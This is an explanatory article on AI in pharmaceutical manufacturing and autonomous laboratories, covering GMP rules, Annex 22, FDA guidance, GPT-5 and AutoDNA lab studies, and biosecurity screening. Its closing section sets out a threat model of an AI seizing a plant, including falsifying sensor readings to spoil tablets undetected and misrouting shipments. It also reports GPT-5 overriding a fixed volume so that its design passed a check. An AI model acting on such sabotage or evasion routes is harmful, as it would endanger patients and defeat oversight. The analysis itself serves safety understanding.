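Testing a tablet usually destroys it, so a company can test only a few from each batch. GMP is meant to ensure that the rest are the same. The company must write down how it makes the medicine and, before selling any, show that the process reliably gives a product of the right quality (process validation). Workers must then follow the written procedure and record what they did.

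American rules give a factory's quality unit the power to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, procedures, specifications and finished batches. The unit must also review the production records before the company releases a batch. It is separate from the production department, so the people under pressure to ship a batch do not approve it. In the European Union, a named professional called the Qualified Person must also certify each batch. Software may prepare the evidence under either system, but a person must make the decision and take responsibility for it.

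### How a continuous tablet line controls itself

Most companies still make tablets in batches. Workers load powder into a blender, run it for a set time, test samples and move the powder to the next machine. On a continuous line, powder goes in at one end while tablets come out at the other, for hours or days at a time. In 2015 the FDA approved one of the first drugs made this way, Vertex's cystic fibrosis medicine Orkambi. A year later the FDA let Janssen switch an HIV drug, Prezista, from batch to continuous production.

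Suppose a line makes 200-milligram tablets that should each contain 20 milligrams of drug. The powder then has to be 10% drug, and the line keeps it there in four steps:

1. One feeder supplies 2 kilograms of drug an hour and another supplies 18 kilograms of filler. Each feeder sits on a scale, and its controller calculates the flow from how quickly the feeder gets lighter. If the flow drops, the controller turns the feed screw faster.
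2. A blender mixes the two streams. A sensor shines near-infrared light on the mixture, and a statistical model converts the pattern of reflected light into a percentage of drug.
3. If the reading drifts to 9.8%, a second controller raises the set point of the drug feeder.
4. If the reading leaves the permitted range, say 9.5% to 10.5%, a gate diverts the material to waste until the blend recovers.

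The gate has to open at the right time and stay open long enough. Because the blender spreads out disturbances, a gap of a few seconds in the drug feed can affect the mixture for several minutes. Engineers measure this spread in advance by adding a pulse of tracer and tracking how it comes out over time. If the software diverts six minutes of output, the line loses 2 kilograms of powder, or 10,000 tablets. In a batch blender, the same fault might spoil everything in the vessel.

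A dirty sensor window could lead the controller to adjust a good blend and spoil it. The software can guard against this by comparing instruments. If the scales show the right flows but the sensor reads 9%, one of them is wrong, and an operator has to find out which.

Engineers train the statistical model in step 2 on blends whose strength they already know. The model is static, meaning that they freeze its parameters before use, and it only turns light readings into a percentage.

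### Testing without waiting for the laboratory

A company normally sends sample tablets to a laboratory and waits days or weeks for the results. In real-time release testing, it uses measurements from the production line instead. If the blend is 9.8% drug and a tablet weighs 202 milligrams, the tablet contains about 19.8 milligrams of drug. Other properties take more modelling. For example, a model might estimate how fast a tablet will dissolve from the tablet's hardness and the size of the powder grains.

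Regulators must approve these methods before a company relies on them. Under European GMP rules, a company whose real-time results fail cannot use ordinary laboratory tests to release the batch instead, which prevents it from choosing whichever result it prefers.

In real-time release testing, the quality unit still decides whether to release a batch, but it looks at different evidence. In 20 hours, the example line makes two million tablets, and a sensor that takes a reading every five seconds produces 14,400 readings. No reviewer will study every reading, so the quality unit usually depends on software to pick out the alarms and unusual trends.

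| Decision | On a continuous tablet line | Automated? |
|---|---|---|
| What to make | Managers choose an authorised product and a quantity, sometimes with planning software | Mostly not |
| Recipe | Scientists develop it and a regulator approves it | No |
| How the machines run | Controllers adjust the line and divert bad material, within limits that engineers set | Almost entirely |
| Release | Instruments and software supply the evidence, and the quality unit decides | The testing, but not the decision |

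This is nearly the reverse of Anduril's Arsenal-1, where software rewrites the work instructions and people do almost all the physical work.

### How many companies use AI in production

CRB, a company that designs and builds drug factories, surveyed more than 400 research and manufacturing professionals for a 2026 report covered by the trade news site BioSpace. Only 1% said they used AI in most or all of their clinical or commercial manufacturing. Another 8% were scaling it up for many applications, and 17% for a few.

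The remaining 74% were not yet scaling up AI: 31% planned to use it within three years, 31% were considering it without a formal plan, and 12% had no plans. Respondents used AI much more where GMP doesn't apply, with 56% using it for administrative work and 45% in drug discovery. Almost half named accuracy or quality as a major concern in manufacturing, and the next most common complaint was the lack of good standards for validating AI.

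These figures count people rather than factories, and several respondents may work for the same company. CRB also sells its services to the industry it surveyed. Someone whose tablet line uses a near-infrared model might not think of it as AI, so the survey could have missed some older uses. The results are still consistent with the view that AI has so far spread slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

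*Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), a paper from IFPMA, the trade association of research-based drug companies, describes how some early adopters build a "digital twin", a model of a process that can predict, for example, how much antibody a tank of cells will yield. If the twin is wrong, it can waste money when used to schedule production, and it can change the medicine when used inside the control system.

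Some companies use image-recognition models to inspect filled vials. In some countries, every vial of an injected drug must be inspected. Inspection by eye is slow, and older camera software rejects many good vials. Generative AI, which includes large language models, mostly drafts reports for trained staff to check. According to IFPMA, most current manufacturing applications use "locked" algorithms, which do not learn during operation.

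### The firm whose AI never mentioned validation

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small firm in Livonia, Michigan, that made homeopathic products, used AI much less carefully. FDA investigators inspected it in October 2025, and the FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab MARCS-CMS 722591* (2026), a warning letter to the owner dated 2 April, describes what they found.

The owner told the investigators that the firm had used AI agents to create its product specifications, procedures and master production records, which set out how to make each batch. When the investigators pointed out that the firm had sold its products without validating the process, she replied that she had not known the law required validation, because the AI agent "never told" her.

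The FDA objected that nobody had properly reviewed the AI-drafted documents, not that AI had been used to draft them. This failure broke an existing rule on the quality unit's duties. If the firm ever resumes production, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any AI output it uses for GMP work.

The case can't show that AI made the products unsafe. Investigators also found insects, filth and leaves in the plant, and a loading door that opened directly from the production area to the outdoors. The firm had not tested finished products for harmful microbes, properly checked its ingredients, or reviewed batch records before release. Factories had such problems long before language models existed, and an owner facing the FDA has a reason to blame her software. The case is also weak evidence about large companies with hundreds of trained quality staff.

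The Purolea case shows that a firm can delegate its recipes and procedures to AI without connecting it to any machine. The mistake was also an omission, so someone who didn't already know the rules could have read every document the AI wrote without noticing that validation was missing. The investigators learned about the AI because the owner told them, and a firm that kept quiet might have passed off the same documents as its own work. Purolea stopped production, but unexpired products were still in distribution when the FDA wrote to the firm.

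### Europe's draft rule

The European Union's good manufacturing practice (GMP) annex on computer systems, Annex 11, was last substantially updated in 2011 and was not written for machine learning, as European Pharmaceutical Review points out. In July 2025 the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of medicines inspectorates from many countries, proposed a new annex, *Annex 22*. It is only six pages long and covers AI models in "critical" applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

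Under the draft, a model in a critical application must be static and deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output. Companies could not use models that keep learning during use, or generative AI, including language models, in these applications. They could still use a language model for non-critical work if a qualified person took responsibility for checking that its output was suitable.

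The near-infrared model on the tablet line would probably qualify under the draft, but an agent that changed the line's set points in response to instructions in ordinary language would not. Although the draft never mentions agents, it excludes generative AI, which includes any agent built on a language model.

### If human inspectors catch 92% of defects

The draft requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Suppose a plant wants to replace its human vial inspectors with a camera system. It first has to measure the inspectors' performance, which it can do by hiding vials with known defects among good ones. If they catch 92% of the defective vials, the camera system has to catch at least 92%.

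Overall accuracy would be a poor target for a system that inspects vials. If 1% of vials are defective, a system that accepts every vial is right 99% of the time. The plant needs to measure separately how many bad vials the system catches and how many good ones it rejects.

The 92% also doesn't show how results differ between defects, which can be important. In this invented test, the model does better overall but much worse on cracked vials, the most important defect because cracks can let in bacteria.

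| Defect | Vials in the test | Caught by people | Caught by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratched glass | 900 | 828 (92%) | 882 (98%) |
| Cracked glass | 100 | 92 (92%) | 70 (70%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 920 (92%) | 952 (95.2%) |

Under the draft, the plant would divide its test data into such subgroups where they matter, and could set a different pass mark for each. An expert in the process would have to set these marks before the test, so nobody could lower them afterwards to let the model pass.

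The test also has to be large enough. If a model catches 95 of 100 defective vials, its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 89% to 98%, too wide a range to show that it beats the inspectors. If it catches 950 of 1,000, the range narrows to about 93.5% to 96%.

The plant must keep the test vials away from the people who train the model. Otherwise the model might memorize those vials instead of learning what a crack looks like. The draft would have the plant set test data aside before training or collect it afterward, and log everyone who opens it. During testing the plant should also record which features led to each decision, for example with a heat map over the image. The map might show that the model was reacting to a mark on the tray.

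When the model's confidence in an answer is low, the plant should consider having it mark the vial "undecided" so that a person can look at it. If the plant later buys vials made of slightly darker glass, it has to assess whether the model needs a new test, even though the software hasn't changed.

### An AI that passed every individual check

In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a model that went wrong after a change of this kind. One of his clients used AI to classify deviations (departures from approved procedure) as high, medium or low risk. The quality team approved each classification, and each looked reasonable.

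When the company compared several months of results, it found that the model had never rated a deviation at one site as high risk, although some should have been. The model had been trained on a factory that made sterile products, and this site did packaging. When words such as "sterile" were missing, the model rated the deviation medium or low. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the model at a site it was not trained on.

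The draft allows a company to test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision, but the company then has to define that person's responsibility, train them and monitor how consistently they perform. For some uses it may have to check every output. People at Bhandari's client approved every output but still missed the pattern. Monitoring the model's results across sites would have helped more than asking the same reviewers to read more carefully.

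### The dispute over generative AI

IFPMA calls the draft "very prescriptively and restrictively" worded. It wants regulators to judge each use by its risk and to start from the GMP rules they already have. It also worries about the text's reach, because the annexes are regulation, not just advice, and other PIC/S members may adopt them. If America and Europe set different rules, companies selling the same medicine in both places would have to satisfy both sets.

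IFPMA also complains that regulators may expect more of software than of people. It agrees that human oversight can weaken when staff get used to accepting an AI's answers, and that reviewers need proper training. But it argues that setting a fair standard for the AI requires measuring how well people do the same job. Brian Drapeau, a consultant who advises drug companies on AI, thinks most companies have never done this. Vial inspection is one of the easier jobs to measure, since a plant can count the defects people miss. Measuring how often an experienced reviewer misjudges the cause of a contamination would be much harder.

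Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, also explains why a language model would struggle to meet the draft's other requirements, even without the explicit exclusion:

- The company usually can't inspect what the model learned from, so it can't prove that the test questions were absent from the training data.
- When the model explains its answer, the explanation is just more generated text and may not reflect how it reached the answer.
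- The probability it assigns to its next word doesn't measure whether a statement is true, so it may not know when to answer "undecided".
- The supplier may change the model without the company's knowledge.

Companies could deal with some of these problems by testing a model on confidential records written after its training ended, which the draft suggests as one way to keep test data independent. They could also run a fixed copy on their own computers so that no supplier could alter it. Unreliable explanations and confidence are harder to fix, and they matter most when a reviewer has only a few minutes to decide whether to trust an answer.

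Drapeau proposes testing a particular person using a particular version of a system for a particular task, instead of trying to validate the model alone. Reviewers might have to find an invented reference or an altered fact while working at normal speed. This seems more useful than a general course on the risks of AI, although a company would have to repeat the test whenever the person's role, the task or the system changed materially.

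### What regulators are considering now

The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, according to Pharmaceutical Online. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose inspectors are drafting the text, then began to reconsider the exclusion. In Bioprocess Online's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EMA inspectors' working group, explained that the drafters are considering focusing less on whether a model is deterministic and more on how it could affect product quality and patients, and how a company could reduce the risk.

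A workshop was held on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to gather evidence. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, lists the questions for the experts. Many concern guardrails, which are controls meant to prevent, detect or contain a model's errors. EMA asked how reliably they catch invented data, whether they keep working after someone updates the model, and how much human oversight a company would still need. It also asked whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for generative AI regardless of the safeguards.

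The public first day of EMA's Annex 22 workshop may have leaned towards industry's view. *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from industry and professional associations to introduce all six topics. EMA had also invited academics and other regulators, and its drafting group reviewed the contributions in private on the second day.

Risk is a better basis for a rule than determinism, because a language model with its randomness switched off could still give the same wrong answer every time. But an outright exclusion of language models is easier for inspectors to enforce, since telling whether a plant uses one takes less judgement than deciding whether its guardrails are good enough. A risk-based rule would suit a company with strong internal controls better than one like Purolea.

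The text was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of the last quarter of 2026 for giving the Commission a final version. EMA's later *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting on data and AI puts publication in early 2027. Until then, the exclusion of generative AI is a non-binding proposal.

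### What the FDA expects

The United States has no equivalent of Annex 22. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI in drug manufacturing in 2023 and a broader draft guidance in January 2025, which Drapeau still cited as a draft in August 2026. The guidance covers AI that produces information to support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It doesn't exclude any type of model. A company has to show that its model is credible for a defined use, in seven steps:

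1. State the question the model will help to answer.
2. Define what the model will do and what other evidence people will use.
3. Assess the risk.
4. Plan how to show that the model is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results, including any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for that use.

The risk in step 3 depends on how much the model influences the decision and how bad a wrong decision would be. For example, a camera system might check whether each vial contains enough medicine, since an underfilled vial could harm a patient. If the plant also measures the contents of sample vials before release, the camera system has less influence, and the company needs less evidence that the system works.

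In another draft from January 2025, on checks during production, the FDA advised companies to pair process models with tests or measurements of the actual material, because a model's assumptions may stop holding partway through a run. On the tablet line, this would mean keeping the near-infrared sensor even if a digital twin could predict the blend's strength from the feeder speeds.

The FDA and EMA also issued joint principles for AI in drug development in January 2026, but IFPMA notes that they do not specifically address manufacturing. The Purolea letter is a more concrete indication of what the FDA will accept for language models in factories. A company may use one to help write procedures and specifications if its quality unit reviews and clears the result. Under the current European draft, that review would not be enough to permit a language model in a critical application.

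Neither regulator's AI rules address which medicines a company chooses to make. The FDA's draft guidance excludes AI that only makes a company's internal operations more efficient, and Annex 22 covers making a medicine properly after a company has decided to make it. A company could probably let a language model plan its product range, and drop an old antibiotic on the model's advice, without breaching either text. However, American law requires makers of many important drugs to warn the FDA before they stop production, normally six months ahead. The agency can then look for other suppliers.

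## What autonomous laboratories can already do

In a few laboratories, a general-purpose AI model writes a recipe, robots try it, and the model uses the result to write the next one. In the factories described so far, software mostly carries out recipes people wrote. These laboratories are the closest general-purpose AI has come to directing physical production, but they make tiny quantities, and people still stock and service the machines.

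### The closed cycle

Engineers call this arrangement a closed loop because the results return to the software that chose the experiment. Suppose a laboratory wants a cheaper mixture for making a protein. The cycle has four steps:

1. The model proposes a batch of mixtures and specifies how much of each ingredient goes into each well, a tiny cup in a plastic plate.
2. Checking software rejects any design that the machines could not carry out, such as one that would overfill a well.
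3. Other software turns the remaining designs into commands. Robots dispense the liquids, carry the plates to an incubator and measure the protein.
4. The measurements go back to the model, which looks for patterns and proposes the next batch.

Drug companies have used robots for parts of the third step for years, but a scientist used to provide the link from the fourth step back to the first. Ginkgo Bioworks' *What is an autonomous lab?* describes the aim as a laboratory that people can program by stating their scientific intent. A user would ask how an enzyme behaves under certain conditions, without having to tell a robot where to move each pipette tip.

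### GPT-5 and a cheaper protein mixture

The best-documented example comes from OpenAI and Ginkgo, an American biotechnology company. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes how Smith, Wong and colleagues connected the language model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston, an automated facility that runs experiments for remote customers.

One research team wanted to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins without living cells. Technicians break open bacteria and keep the extract, which contains the machinery that builds proteins. They add DNA that encodes the protein they want, along with salts, building blocks and a source of energy. The ingredients affect one another, so the best mixture is hard to guess. The test protein glows green, so a machine can measure the yield from the light.

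Each plate had 384 wells and was used to test 78 mixtures, with four wells for each mixture. A well held 20 microlitres, less than a drop of water. The work took six rounds over six months.

| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 relied on its training, with no earlier results |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | GPT-5 received the first results |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Staff began to stock ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
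| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | GPT-5 got internet access, a computer and a rival laboratory's paper; staff supplied better DNA and cell extract |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Much the same approach |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Criteria written by human experts helped to select the designs |

The published totals don't quite agree. Smith and colleagues give 480 plates and 29,527 mixtures for the six rounds, but their counts for each round add up to 28,008 mixtures. They also give more than 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures for the whole project, without explaining the difference. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives the larger figures for the six rounds.

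The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram. The previous record, from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University, was $698. The new mixture yielded 27% more protein per litre, and a litre cost roughly $1,280 instead of $1,676, so higher yield and cheaper ingredients contributed about equally to the lower cost per gram. The $422 covers only the ingredients, not the robots, staff or protein purification.

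### How much people did

In *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026), Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty said that people chose the problem and set the limits on the experiments. Ginkgo's staff also wrote all the protocols that ran the machines. GPT-5 could fill in the amounts for each well, but it could not invent a new sequence of machine operations. People prepared the ingredients and loaded and unloaded the robots.

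Ginkgo's staff also fixed problems that GPT-5 could only point out. In the first round, GPT-5 wrote in its notes that the results varied too much between identical wells. The staff tested the stock solutions by hand and changed several, for example by diluting some so that a machine could dispense them more accurately. The variation then fell from above 40% on some plates to a median of 17%.

The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, when GPT-5 was given access to the internet, analysis software and Jewett's paper on the record it was meant to beat. The staff had also just improved the DNA and the cell extract, so the study cannot show how much each change contributed. Jewett called the resulting recipe "broadly similar" to his own. The study also did not compare GPT-5 with a conventional optimisation program using the same materials, so it cannot show whether GPT-5 did better than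 older software would have.

The record depended partly on manual work. The $422 figure comes from reactions that staff tested by hand in small tubes. In the robots' 384-well plates, the same mixture produced about a tenth as much protein.

All this weakens the claim of autonomy considerably, but GPT-5 still did real scientific work. Before it had seen Jewett's paper, it suggested replacing an expensive set of building blocks with cheaper ones, the change that had been central to his record. It also designed tens of thousands of mixtures itself. Jewett told Scientific American that the result was "a pretty big deal". People decided what to make, the first of the four production decisions, and GPT-5 decided much of the second, the recipe, choosing from a list of ingredients that people stocked.

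The checking software caught most of the bad designs. Smith and colleagues asked GPT-5 for about twice as many designs as they needed because some would fail the check. Only two of the 480 plates that the robots ran had a basic flaw. In one, GPT-5 had overridden the fixed volume of a base solution to make room for other ingredients, and the wells received too much liquid. Staff discovered this gap in the check only after the design had passed, and they then tightened the check.

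For the first three rounds, a second language model in the role of a senior scientist also criticised the designs. Its scores did not clearly predict which designs would work, and costs kept falling after the team stopped using it. The AI review therefore added little measurable benefit in this case, but fixed rules about volumes and ingredients were useful.

The paper had not been peer reviewed when Ginkgo announced it, according to ManufacturingTomorrow. Ginkgo was already selling the improved mixture to other laboratories.

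### AutoDNA

A laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University gives AI more control over the machines. Wu, Wang and colleagues introduced the project in a 2025 preprint, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, and Nature published the team's paper on AutoDNA on 4 November 2026.

AutoDNA divides an experiment among several AI agents. In *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, 江 (2026) reports for the newspaper China Science Daily that these agents search the literature, choose ingredients, design the procedure, write the code for the machines and analyse the results. Each instrument has a plain-language description of what it can do and a standard way for code to call it. The system checks the program before anything runs, then keeps track of which instruments are free.

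In the longest test, a user asked AutoDNA to store digital data and read it back. The system converted the data into a DNA sequence, made the DNA, stored it, read the sequence and decoded it. This took 11,382 machine operations, and the recovered data matched the original exactly.

A chain that long needs very reliable steps. If each of the 11,382 operations had a one-in-10,000 chance of failing, independently of the others, the whole chain would run without a fault only about a third of the time (0.9999^11,382 ≈ 0.32). Storing data is more forgiving than making medicine in one respect, because engineers can encode data with enough redundancy to correct some errors but can't correct a wrong ingredient that way.

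AutoDNA also ran several protocols in parallel 3.2 times faster, and its DNA synthesis yields were comparable to expert-optimised yields, according to EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong’s AutoDNA Coordinates Work Across More Than 20 Types* (2026). Running protocols in parallel can save time without speeding up any single reaction, for example by using a pipetting robot for one experiment while another is in the incubator.

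People still restock the ingredients and maintain the equipment, which includes more than 20 types of instrument. 中村 (2026), in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*, a Japanese article on the project, cautions that AutoDNA can carry out particular experiments in a laboratory people have prepared for them, but cannot take over research in general. But AutoDNA's agents do write the machine code, a task Ginkgo's staff kept for themselves, and they decide much of the recipe and much of how the machines run.

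### Robot chemists

Several groups reported robot chemists in the autumn of 2026. The systems described here searched for better ways to make the kinds of molecules that chemists develop into drugs, but none made a finished medicine.

A robot at the Institute of Organic Chemistry in Warsaw worked for 30 days and found four new reactions, according to Spider's Web's *Polski robot odkrył cztery nowe reakcje. Chemicy oddali mu stery w laboratorium* (2026). These reactions mostly produce one of two mirror-image forms of a molecule, which matters for drugs because the two forms can act differently in the body. The software made more than 3,000 decisions, such as how long and how hot to run a reaction and whether to continue it. The robot could analyse only 40 to 50 mixtures a day, so it ran fewer experiments than the number of decisions might suggest.

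The Warsaw software is a specialized model that its developers trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards for good choices. They gave one version 20 million practice steps in a simulated laboratory, and another 10 million, before either controlled the real robot. A closed cycle can therefore work well without a language model, at least when people have defined the search narrowly.

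Google and Molecule.one, a chemistry company, asked Google's language model Gemini 4 Argon and Molecule.one's own AI, Maria, to find a new type of reaction. Within three days the system had an idea and a detailed plan. It designed 384 experiments, which a robotic laboratory ran after chemists adjusted the plan. The key step failed, according to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, which summarises a TechCrunch report.

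Chemists then discovered that two ingredients present in nearly all the experiments were incompatible. Neither they nor the AI had noticed this earlier, and automation had repeated the mistake hundreds of times. One experiment without the troublesome ingredient had worked, so the chemists and the AI replaced that ingredient and tried again. Of the next 96 experiments, 37 succeeded. The project took about a month, which is fast for finding a new reaction, but it needed people to diagnose the problem.

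Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* reports that GPT-5.4 and Maria picked the research area in an earlier project with OpenAI. If the company's own account is accurate, the AI helped decide what to make as well as how to make it.

Fast experiments can also produce wrong conclusions quickly. In 2023, a paper in Nature reported that an automated laboratory called the A-Lab had made dozens of new materials within days. The journal later published a correction, after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists less obvious dangers, including contamination and mixed-up samples. If a robot swaps two samples, the measurements may look normal but belong to the wrong mixtures, and the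 model will use them to plan the next round of experiments.

### A standard for connecting AI to machines

Connecting an AI to a laboratory usually means writing special software for every instrument. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is trying to make this unnecessary with its Model Hardware Standard (MHS). In August 2026 it opened an early version to selected laboratories and manufacturers, and it plans to make the standard open source.

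MHS gives each device a driver, a program that translates simple commands such as "get temperature" and "set temperature" into commands the device accepts. The owner adds notes in ordinary language about details missing from the code, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver then produces a reference file for an agent, listing what the device can measure, what the agent may adjust and which safety limits apply, such as a maximum speed for an arm.

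An agent can direct laboratory devices step by step or write a script for them. In one test, Claude repeatedly moved a laser slightly and checked the beam through a camera until it learned how the movements affected the beam. It then wrote a fixed program that aligned the laser without further reasoning. Such programs could make AI in factories easier to control, because engineers can test them and then lock them against changes.

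The first trials were modest. At Carnegie Mellon University, an agent ran dose-response experiments, which measure how a substance's effect changes with its dose, about three times faster than before. TecnoAndroid's *Claude entra in laboratorio* reports that the agent also judged the quality of one result too low and ran a second, successful cycle without human help. At the drug company Genentech, researchers had to explain to Claude that some errors came from foam in the samples, not software bugs. Anthropic's partners supplied most of these accounts, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's physical reasoning still needs expert oversight.

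Anthropic claims that MHS cuts the time needed to connect devices from weeks or months to hours or minutes. If so, it shortens one of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to slow the spread of AI, though not the others. MHS does not replace a safety interlock, because its limits are in software and depend partly on what the owner wrote, so an error there could produce a wrong limit.

Anthropic has its own biology laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who runs its life sciences work, told Reuters that the company was "in the very early innings" of automating laboratory work with AI, according to Engadget's *Anthropic has set up a bio research lab for physical experiments*. He also said that human oversight remains essential for safety. A source told Reuters that the company wants Claude to direct robots with limited human intervention, according to The Insider's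 *Anthropic открыла собственную биолабораторию и хочет научить Claude управлять роботами*. Anthropic has not disclosed what the laboratory is working on.

### From micrograms to kilograms

A single 20-microlitre reaction with the best GPT-5 mixture makes about 60 micrograms of protein, so making one gram would take more than 16,000 reactions. The wells in all six rounds held less than four litres in total. Making a kilogram would take about 330 litres of mixture and $422,000 of ingredients, if the yield stayed the same.

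The yield would probably be different in a 1,000-litre tank. The best mixture yielded 3.04 grams per litre in small tubes but only 0.29 in the 384-well plates, even though the volume was 20 microlitres in both. Smith and colleagues think the main reason is that less oxygen reaches the liquid in the plates. If a different container can change the yield tenfold, the result from a plate is weak evidence of the yield in a tank.

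Heat causes a similar problem. A tank twice as wide and twice as tall holds eight times as much liquid but has only four times the surface, so heat escapes more slowly for each litre inside. Light also has farther to travel in a larger tank. A team at KAIST, a South Korean university, works around this by pumping the ingredients through a thin tube under a lamp. The team can make more by running the process for longer, without building a larger vessel (정, 2026, *로봇과 빛, 신약 빠르게 만든다*). Its robots mix the ingredients and analyse the product, but researchers set the conditions.

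Scaling up also requires large amounts of cell extract and DNA. For the GPT-5 study, people grew bacteria in five-litre tanks to make the extract, and an outside company produced the DNA. A factory would then have to purify the protein and show that every batch was the same. A medicine would also need a regulator's approval and a plant that follows good manufacturing practice (GMP). A better recipe shortens the development of the reaction but not these later steps. They are possible, though, and at least one company already uses cell-free synthesis in the commercial production of an antibody-based drug.

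The mixture also worked for fewer proteins than the headline suggests. Smith and colleagues used one of their best recipes to make 12 other proteins. A standard test clearly showed six of them, and a more sensitive test detected nine.

Autonomous laboratories produce too little to replace an insulin plant or an explosives factory. Small amounts may still be enough for a diagnostic test or early drug research, or to do harm, particularly with organisms that multiply. The limits of scale are therefore a much stronger safeguard against someone who needs tonnes of a product than against someone who needs a vial.

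### Who is asking, and what they are making

A scientist at the bench knows what is in the tube, but the staff of a cloud laboratory may see only an account name and a file of instructions, which an AI may have written. To prevent misuse, they have to know who is placing the order and what it would produce.

The checks in a closed cycle do not necessarily settle either question. OpenAI describes the validation in the GPT-5 study as ensuring that the robots could physically carry out each design. A harmful experiment can pass such a test if the volumes are right. The study was safe because its scope was narrow. People supplied the DNA, which determines the protein the mixture makes, so GPT-5 could change the recipe but not which protein it produced.

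**Customer checks.** A laboratory can confirm a customer's identity, employer and reason for the work before it opens an account. This would stop some impostors, but a real scientist may also have bad intentions and might pass the identity check easily. Engadget reports that Anthropic stopped several scientists who were using its models to create potential biological weapons. An honest account holder may also never have read what an AI agent ordered, so the laboratory would need a named person responsible for each order and limits on what an agent may order alone. An AI that worked through hired helpers, as in some takeover stories, would have to get past the same checks.

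A company that makes DNA can screen orders by comparing each requested sequence with known dangerous sequences and asking an expert to look at any match. Kapoor and Narayanan count on this kind of control to protect against biological attacks. Screening fits the usual division of work, in which one organisation designs a sequence and another makes it. For example, according to TecnoAndroid, Claude designed new proteins in a project that Anthropic published in August 2026, and the companies Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience made and tested them.

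AutoDNA designs DNA and makes it in the same system. If no outside supplier is there to refuse an order, screening would have to be built into the laboratory or its machines. Comparing DNA with a list of known sequences is also less effective when AI designs something unlike anything on the list. A reviewer would then have to predict what the product is likely to do, which is much harder.

DNA screening doesn't help with ordinary chemicals. Martin Burke, a chemist at the University of Illinois, has developed a way to assemble many molecules from more than 300 ready-made blocks, so a robot needs only a few standard operations. According to Techno-Science's *Machines could assemble molecules like Lego bricks*, he recognises that this could let more people create new compounds. He proposes software that automatically detects potentially dangerous molecules, and independent controls on the systems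 that make them.

**Human review of protocols.** An experienced biologist may see a purpose that a database misses. But the GPT-5 study tested about 160 mixtures a day on average, too many for one person to review carefully. At five minutes each, the reviews would take more than 13 hours a day. A more practical method is to review a protocol once, fix the product and the list of ingredients, and let the AI vary the amounts. Ginkgo's staff did roughly this. The method is harder to apply to AutoDNA, whose agents write new procedures that might each need their own review.

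AI companies can also refuse dangerous requests before they reach a laboratory. OpenAI acknowledges that its results may have implications for biosecurity and assesses such risks under its own safety framework. Anthropic is still developing its safeguards against the misuse of AI that controls physical equipment. But MHS works with any company's models, so once the standard is open source, someone could connect a model without such safeguards. Only the laboratory or its suppliers could then block a dangerous request.

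The law addresses what a laboratory makes and the machines it uses more clearly than the requests it receives. The conventions that ban biological and chemical weapons don't explain how a laboratory should recognise a dangerous request. The European Union's Machinery Regulation will cover AI-based safety functions from 20 January 2027, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude to work with factory*. Like interlocks, these functions can protect a technician from a robot arm but can't assess what the robot is making. Burke's laboratory has brought together an international group from chemistry, medicine, AI, industry and education to propose rules for automated molecule-making, and it expects to report in early 2027.

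## Whether an AI could take over a plant without permission

Screening orders protects a laboratory from its customers, but an AI that seized the machines would not have to place an order. How hard a seizure would be depends on what the AI was trying to do. Stopping production would be easiest, spoiling the product without anyone noticing would be harder, and making the plant produce something else would be hardest.

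### What each kind of attack would need

An attacker can halt a plant without controlling any machine in it. Safety interlocks stop machinery when something looks wrong, so a few false readings may be enough. A medicine factory may also have to stop if its records disappear, even if all its machines work, because the quality unit can't release a batch without reviewing its production records.

An attacker who wants to spoil a product unnoticed also has to deceive everyone who might check it. To weaken the 200-milligram tablets described earlier, so that each contained 14 milligrams of drug instead of 20, the attacker would have to change the feeders and then falsify the readings from both the feeder scales and the near-infrared sensor, which measure the powder in different ways. Even then, a 20-hour run would use 28 kilograms of drug instead of 40, and anyone who weighed the remaining stock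 would find 12 kilograms too much. A faulty missile may be easier to hide because it can sit in storage for years before anyone fires it, though armed forces do test samples.

Making a different product takes much more than access to the controls. A tablet press only compresses powder, so to make a different drug on it, the attacker would need new ingredients, which a supplier has to deliver and the plant's staff have to unload and test. The new tablet might also need different punches and dies, which technicians would have to fit. Written recipes leave out much of what experienced workers know, so even the correct formula could produce tablets that crumble. Everyone involved would also have to believe that the work was normal. False orders and work instructions might persuade some of them, but a single technician with doubts could alert a manager.

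An attacker may find it easier to redirect a product than to alter it. If warehouse staff trusted the shipping software, a false address could send drones to the wrong place, though the attacker would still need someone to collect them.

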